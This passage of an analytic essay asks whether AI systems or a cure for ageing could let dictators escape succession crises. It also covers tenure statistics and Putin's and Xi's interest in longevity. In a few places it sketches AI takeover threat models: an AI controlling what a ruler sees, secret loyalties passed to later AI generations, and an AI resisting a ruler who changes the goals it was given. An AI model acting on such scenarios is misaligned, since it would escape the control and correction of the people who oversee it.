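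The economist Robin Hanson had already criticized the general idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality does not guarantee stable values or a takeover. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a good deal. Software is also immortal, but it "consistently rots". Bacteria, which people thought were immortal until recently, have never stopped competing. Hanson found only one of the book's routes to world domination remotely adequate, a single AI system that rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he considered that unlikely.

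The later constitution proposal partly resolves Hanson's objection about stability. Software mostly degrades because people alter it or because the systems around it change. Reloading an untouched original undoes the alterations, but if the world has changed, the original may be faithful yet badly out of date. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module, but Finnveden and colleagues designed most of their remedies for systems that do not. His point about takeover is stronger, because lasting a long time does not by itself enable an AI system to defeat its rivals. Defeating rivals is probably the weakest part of the plan for most of the world's dictators.

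### Setting it up while people still hold the guns

Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a ruler replace these people with systems loyal only to him, and then dismiss even the allies who had helped him. At a succession, elites have usually backed a new ruler who protects their position, whether or not he continues the old ruler's programme. If AI had replaced the elite, a new ruler would have no elite to win over in this way.

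Some governments have announced plans to automate part of the state. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that a Russian minister thought AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years. The fate of a Chinese system called Zero Trust may be a better guide to what will happen than these announcements. It cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

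Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that a regime with surveillance still relies on henchmen to enforce its orders, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. They can also use the surveillance system for their own purposes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe how officials in Henan reportedly switched bank depositors' Covid health codes to red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, by contrast, expects AI surveillance to help autocrats root out officials who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate. But a closely watched official could still join a mutiny, so this surveillance would not end the dependence that Lian describes.

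Lian and the Forethought paper disagree less than they seem to, because Lian is describing states in which people carry out the arrests, while the Forethought paper describes a future in which robots can. The critical period for a dictator is the transition, when human soldiers still hold most of the weapons and can see that robots may replace them. Finnveden and colleagues think that a regime could increase its stability gradually, first planning for decades and later for centuries. This approach requires less at the start, but it also gives the people who stand to lose their jobs plenty of warning.

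China may be entering this period. By January 2026 Xi Jinping had lost or removed five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, while his armed forces were investing heavily in AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, sees both as responses to Xi's distrust of his army. Lim searched the army's newspaper for articles that reserve the final decision to a human commander and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The articles show that the official line still keeps AI in an assistant's role, but they do not show that officers are resisting Xi, because the newspaper is an organ of the commission he chairs.

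If a ruler gave an AI system command of the army, he might recreate the crown-prince problem. Unlike a human heir, a well-aligned AI system gains nothing from the ruler's early death, and it can wait longer than an eldest son. But the ruler has to decide what it should obey. If it follows his current orders, anyone who can forge them or alter the system could take control of the army. If it follows the goals he first gave it, it has a reason to resist him when he changes them. Franco gave up economic self-sufficiency in 1959, and a system still following his 1940 goals might have resisted the change.

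The ruler could tell the system to obey him while he lives and to follow the stored goals after he dies. The system would then have to detect his death, which the people around him could hide or fake. The case of Iran's unseen Supreme Leader shows how hard this can be to check.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that dictators are unusually vulnerable to their own algorithms. SuperSummary's guide to his 2024 book *Nexus* quotes him calling them "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". An AI system that controls what a ruler sees can control his decisions, and he cannot keep it in line through fear and punishment, as he does human subordinates. Harari has said that such a takeover is far easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, and that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among those at the top. A ruler who planned to leave his state to an AI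 system would have to trust it that much.

Harari's argument assumes that the system's aims differ from the ruler's. If alignment works, the threat to the ruler comes instead from the people who maintain the system. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that eventually sold the throne. They can delay a warning or change which threats the system reports, and a ruler who cannot follow their work may not notice. Gunitsky allows that AI systems may eventually maintain themselves, and one prominent researcher told him they soon would. Forethought warns that even then, the company that built the systems could have given them a secret loyalty that they pass on to each new generation. Most dictators would also have to rent the technology from abroad, where they do not control the supply. In June 2026 an American export-control order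 led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for every customer until the end of the month. A ruler who relied on those models would have lost access to them.

A ruler whose whole army answers to one AI system cannot use one commander to remove another, as the Roman emperor Tiberius did in AD 31. Sejanus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard, controlled much of what reached Tiberius on Capri. Tiberius secretly gave the command to another officer, Macro, who helped to bring Sejanus down. A ruler could divide his army among several independently built AI systems, as Forethought recommends that democracies do, but after his death those systems would have to agree on what he had wanted, and each would control part of the army.

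## Rulers who live much longer

Clare's other way to avoid the succession problem is a medical cure for ageing. A ruler who didn't age could keep giving orders himself, so his regime would not need an AI system to work out what he had wanted. But a cure would only postpone the succession, because enemies could still kill or overthrow him, or he could die in an accident. He could also change his mind about what his regime was for.

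Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, lost power while still alive. He spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink called Nar, according to 80,000 Hours. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* (2022) describes how he gave the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept much of his influence as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev, then 81, out of that post and arrested powerful allies of his, including the head of intelligence.

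### From elixirs to organ transplants

Other rulers have made greater efforts to extend their lives, with no more success. Several Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il Sung funded longevity research and had transfusions of young Koreans' blood, but died at 82. According to Caplan, Stalin also had a life-extension programme.

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and longevity. Chinese state television was supplying the footage to Reuters and other news agencies, according to Global News (2025). According to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025), Xi said that people could soon live to 150, and Putin said that continual transplants could bring immortality. Semafor adds that repeated transplants probably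 would not work, because ageing affects the whole body.

Putin seems to be serious about longevity. *How Putin turned the pursuit of longevity into a $26 billion project* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report that Globes republished in Hebrew, describes research on miniature pigs, organ printing and genetics. In November 2026 the Kurchatov Institute, run by a close friend of Putin's, was reported to have helped set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates (Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026)).

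Nobody has yet shown that any treatment can add decades to a healthy person's life, and the longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports on a prize of up to $81 million for developing, by 2030, a treatment that makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger. Many of the clinicians its reporter met doubted that anyone would succeed. AI may well speed up the search for drugs, but it can do less to shorten the trials. Researchers can quickly measure whether a drug changes signs of ageing in the blood, but finding out whether it lets people live to 130 takes decades. A ruler in his seventies could take the drug before anyone knew whether it extended life, as the emperors did with theirs.

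### Would Stalin still be in power?

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if he were immortal. He argued that Stalin had worked out how to gain and keep absolute power, and that nothing outside the country could have forced him to change course once he had nuclear weapons.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reached a very different conclusion about dictators in general. He described his work in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). Using databases of political leaders, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of losing power at each moment. When he removed the effect of ageing, the most authoritarian rulers stayed in power about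 four years longer on average, up from roughly twelve. Sandberg explained that a new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his rivals, then slowly rises again, only partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most are removed by the people around them.

Sandberg called this "a little statistical model" he had been playing with. His interviewer later told Caplan that Sandberg had written a paper on it, but no published version seems to exist, so nobody else can check which rulers he included or how he treated those still in office.

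An 80% chance of staying in power for the 65 years from 1953 to 2018 implies that Stalin's risk of losing power was about 0.34% a year. Sandberg's figures imply a risk of something like 6% a year for an average dictator who does not age. At that rate, Stalin would have had about a 2% chance of lasting until 2018.

Caplan replied that "real hardcore totalitarian" rulers are different. Of the totalitarian regimes he had discussed, he could think of only one that did not last as long as its leader, Pol Pot's in Cambodia, which had no nuclear weapons when Vietnam invaded. He accepted that a ruler can fall before he has complete control of the system. That makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a fallen ruler's control was incomplete. Caplan does offer one sign of complete control that can be checked in advance, which is that people expect to die for a word of criticism.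 But few rulers have ever met that standard, and none for longer than a human lifetime.

A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a related objection to Sandberg's figure, arguing that the variation between dictators matters more than the average. A cure for ageing would not have helped Bachir Gemayel, whose enemies killed him three weeks after he was elected president of Lebanon in 1982, but it would probably have helped Stalin. The important question for the long-term future is whether even one or two dictators in a hundred could stay in power for a thousand years.

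Existing data can hardly settle how long an ageless ruler would stay in power. Suppose a database includes five rulers with an exceptionally strong grip on power, each observed for 30 years, and none was overthrown. That record is what one would expect if the risk of overthrow were 0.1% a year, and an ageless ruler would then last 1,000 years on average. But there would still be about a 5% chance of the same record if the risk were 2% a year, and he would then last only 50 years on average.

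### When ageing matters most

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, about different rulers. The following illustrative figures assume that a ruler faces the same risk of overthrow every year and, unless ageing is cured, a 2% yearly risk of dying naturally. His average time in power is then one divided by his total yearly risk.

| Yearly risk of overthrow | Share of rulers who die in office | Average rule with natural death | Average rule without it |
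|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 25% | 12.5 years | 16.7 years |
| 0.5% | 80% | 40 years | 200 years |

The first row roughly reproduces Sandberg's result. In the second, AI surveillance and automated police have cut the risk of overthrow to a twelfth of what it was, and a cure for ageing adds 160 years instead of four, because ageing matters most once the other threats have gone. For an ordinary dictator, though, better protection alone lengthens his rule from 12.5 years to 40, far more than a cure for ageing alone would. Caplan in effect treats Stalin as belonging in the second row, even though Stalin had no AI.

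Even the ageless ruler in the second row would have less than a 1% chance of staying in power for 1,000 years. For a 50% chance, his risk of losing power from all causes, including plane crashes and assassination, would have to be about 0.07% a year.

Real risks are not constant. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, find that for rulers who depend on a small group of supporters, the risk of removal under a country's normal rules falls steeply with time in office. But the risk of a coup or revolution stays roughly level once they adjust for the ruler's age. If that also held over centuries, an ageless dictator would not become much safer from coups and revolutions by staying in power longer.

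The share of rulers who die in office gives a rough idea of where actual dictators fall in the table. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied the 181 leaders, excluding monarchs, who ran autocracies between 1992 and 2019. Among personalist rulers who had held power for at least twenty years, death in office was the most common exit, at 40%, followed by revolt at 20% and civil war at 13%. Among those aged 65 or over, half died in office. Under the table's assumptions, abolishing natural death would double the time these older rulers had left. They ruled for 36 years on average, about 16 of them after the twentieth year. Doubling those 16 would bring the total to about 52 years, which is still within a subject's lifetime.

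A mild version of both changes may already be happening. Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Of the three explanations Nyrup tests, longer lives and better methods of keeping power both fit the evidence better than dictators taking office later. He also links the trend to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Even a treatment that extended life modestly would therefore matter, well before anyone lived to 150. Putin can legally stay in office until 2036, when he will be 83, and ten more healthy years could make him less likely to leave then.

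### Loyal insiders and impatient enemies

A cure for ageing would also change how people behave towards the ruler, because his supporters and his enemies make plans around his death.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain the supporters' side with a simple model. Call the chance that the ruler lives through the coming period *h*, and the chance that a new ruler would keep a particular supporter *g*. A loyal supporter keeps his privileges if the ruler lives, or if the ruler dies and the next one happens to retain him. A supporter who defects to a rival has only the second kind of chance:

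Loyalty: *h* + (1 − *h*)*g*

Defection: *g*

Advantage of loyalty: *h*(1 − *g*)

Suppose that *g* is 10% and that a ruler of 75 has a 97% chance of living another year but a 60% chance of living another ten. A cure for ageing then raises the advantage of loyalty only from 87 to 90 percentage points for a supporter who thinks one year ahead, but from 54 to 90 for one who thinks ten years ahead.

To test the idea, the two political scientists collected the causes of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. They reasoned that insiders would probably have noticed a chronic illness such as cancer, but not an infection that had yet to strike. Leaders close to death from a chronic illness were nearly four times as likely to lose power to domestic opponents as healthy ones, compared with about two and a half times for leaders close to death from other natural causes. Economic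 growth tended to rise as chronically ill leaders approached death, which counts against the explanation that they lost power because they governed badly. The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both seriously ill when their supporters failed to save them from popular uprisings.

Opponents outside the regime have the opposite incentive. They can wait for the dictator to die, much as a losing party in a democracy waits for the next election, and waiting is easier if he is 80 than if he is 45. *Alternation through Death* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2018) examined 160 countries between 1960 and 2008 and found that violent rebellion was less likely under older dictators, while a leader's age made no such difference in democracies. If opponents learned that the ruler would never grow old, they would lose this reason to wait rather than rebel.

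Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that ten more years of age raise a ruler's risk of removal by coup, revolution or similar means by about 60%. The risk could rise even if people start fewer rebellions against an old ruler, because his own guards may become less willing to defend him. If so, a ruler who didn't age would face more rebels but have more reliable guards. The guards probably matter more, since Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that mass protests usually succeed when the security forces stand aside or turn on the ruler. He could make the guards more loyal still by controlling who else received the anti-ageing treatment. If AI systems replaced the guards, his protection would no longer depend on his health, and rebels would have little chance whatever his age.

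Agelessness would make the crown-prince problem worse if the ruler named an heir. Tullock favoured the eldest son because he is young enough to wait, but even a young son could not count on outliving a father who does not age. The ruler could refuse to name anyone, since he would have less reason to name an heir than a mortal ruler has. If a helicopter crash then killed him after 150 years, the regime would have no heir and, unless his officials had also stopped ageing, nobody who remembered the last succession.

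### What would happen to the regime and its goals

A cure for ageing would benefit the regime less than the ruler, because an ageless ruler could leave only in the ways that most often bring a regime down. Between 1946 and 2012, regimes fell after 13% of rulers' natural deaths and 57% of their other exits. Suppose those rates held and each new ruler faced the same risks as the last. With a 6% yearly risk of overthrow, abolishing natural death would extend the average regime's life only from about 27 years to 29. With a 0.5% risk, it would extend it from about 180 years to 350.

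Regimes might also end differently. In Lyutova's interview *A very grim portrait*, Frantz says that a long personalist dictatorship is most likely to give way to democracy if it ends in revolt. If rulers stopped dying naturally, a larger share of long dictatorships would end that way, though people might have to wait much longer for a revolt.

A ruler who lived much longer would probably preserve his goals better than a successor would, since dictators tend to make few changes after their first year. But Stalin defended a fairly tolerant policy towards private farming in the mid-1920s, and by the end of the decade he was forcing peasants onto collective farms. Having reversed himself within five years, he might have done so again over the next hundred. Sandberg also suggests that a human brain may eventually fill up and start to forget, in which case a 600-year-old dictator might remember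 little of why he seized power, but nobody has lived long enough to test this.
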